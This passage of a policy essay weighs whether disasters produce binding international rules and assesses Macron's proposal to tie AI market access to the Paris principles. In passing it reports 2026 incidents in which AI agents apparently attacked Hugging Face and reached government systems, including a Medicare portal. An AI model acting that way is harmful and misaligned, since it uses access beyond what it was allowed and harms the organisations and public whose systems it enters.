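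Both cases support the claim only in part. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted conventions on warning and helping one another after a nuclear accident. But they did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on mutual review rather than penalties. After the financial crisis, a committee of regulators from fewer than 30 jurisdictions wrote the new capital standards, and national authorities put them into law. The crisis produced strong rules because regulators in the main financial centres could act without waiting for every state.

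Disasters can also lead to weak rules or none. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members were still negotiating a key annex to their Pandemic Agreement in 2026. Anyone who studies only successful regimes will find a crisis behind many of them and overlook the crises that changed little. The Montreal Protocol suggests that a disaster isn't always necessary either, because governments acted on a scientific warning before the worst harm occurred.

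The AI incidents of 2026 have been a small test of the disaster theory. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and reached government systems, the Security Council met, the United States and China planned an incident channel, and Macron obtained the Paris commitments. Governments and companies responded, but they made no new binding international rule for frontier developers. Supporters of the theory can answer that the harm was too small. The theory is hard to disprove because they can say the same after every crisis that produces no such rule.

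A larger disaster could even make agreement harder. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several American states and officials suspected a Chinese developer, Washington might tighten chip controls instead of negotiating a treaty. A disaster could also be too severe to recover from, and better rules afterwards would then help little.

Chatham House warns that crises have not reliably produced good governance and that the results depend on preparation. Governments could agree now on how to preserve server records after an attack and which laboratories may examine them, so that in a crisis they would have evidence both sides might accept. Such preparation is especially important to weak states, because leaders in an emergency may call only the few governments they think they need.

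### Macron's market condition

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreement to the Paris principles should be a condition for market access. This could put pressure on developers without waiting for a disaster and, unlike UN talks, would not need American or Chinese consent. It would not bind either government, but it could affect the companies that build frontier AI in their countries.

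As with the EU AI Act, the pressure on a developer would depend on how much it earns where the condition applies. If only Barbados adopted the condition, a developer might leave, and Barbadians would lose the service. The proposal therefore depends on large markets acting first.

France cannot easily provide such a market alone. The AI Act sets common rules for all 27 EU members, and a separate French condition for AI models could conflict with them. The Élysée's list of participants in the Paris meeting included no EU representative, according to dpa-AFX. Macron would need to persuade the European Commission and other EU governments to change the act, and some of those governments want fewer duties for companies.

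The act already covers much of what the Paris Call asks of developers. The call would mainly add a stronger role for outside evaluators, more public results and a promise to be able to shut models down. For countries without an AI law, such as Barbados, the condition would be a much bigger change.

A signature alone would also be a poor condition, because a company could sign, evaluate its model badly and keep selling. Governments would have to turn each principle into a duty that someone can check, for example by requiring a developer to give an approved laboratory access for 30 days before a release and to report a serious incident within 48 hours. They would also have to decide who approves the laboratory. Such duties would be easier to defend under international trade rules if they applied equally to the French developer Mistral and its American competitors.

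Conditions on market access would not stop people from downloading a model with public weights, and its developer may earn nothing in the countries concerned. But they could address some dangers inside a company. If access had depended on monitoring internal tests, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to watch for intrusions like the one into the Medicare portal.

The United States might retaliate with tariffs or tighter limits on chips, which small countries would be least able to bear. The EU could reduce this danger by applying the condition first and letting smaller states use its test results. Barbados might then get much of the protection through the Brussels Effect, without threatening anyone.
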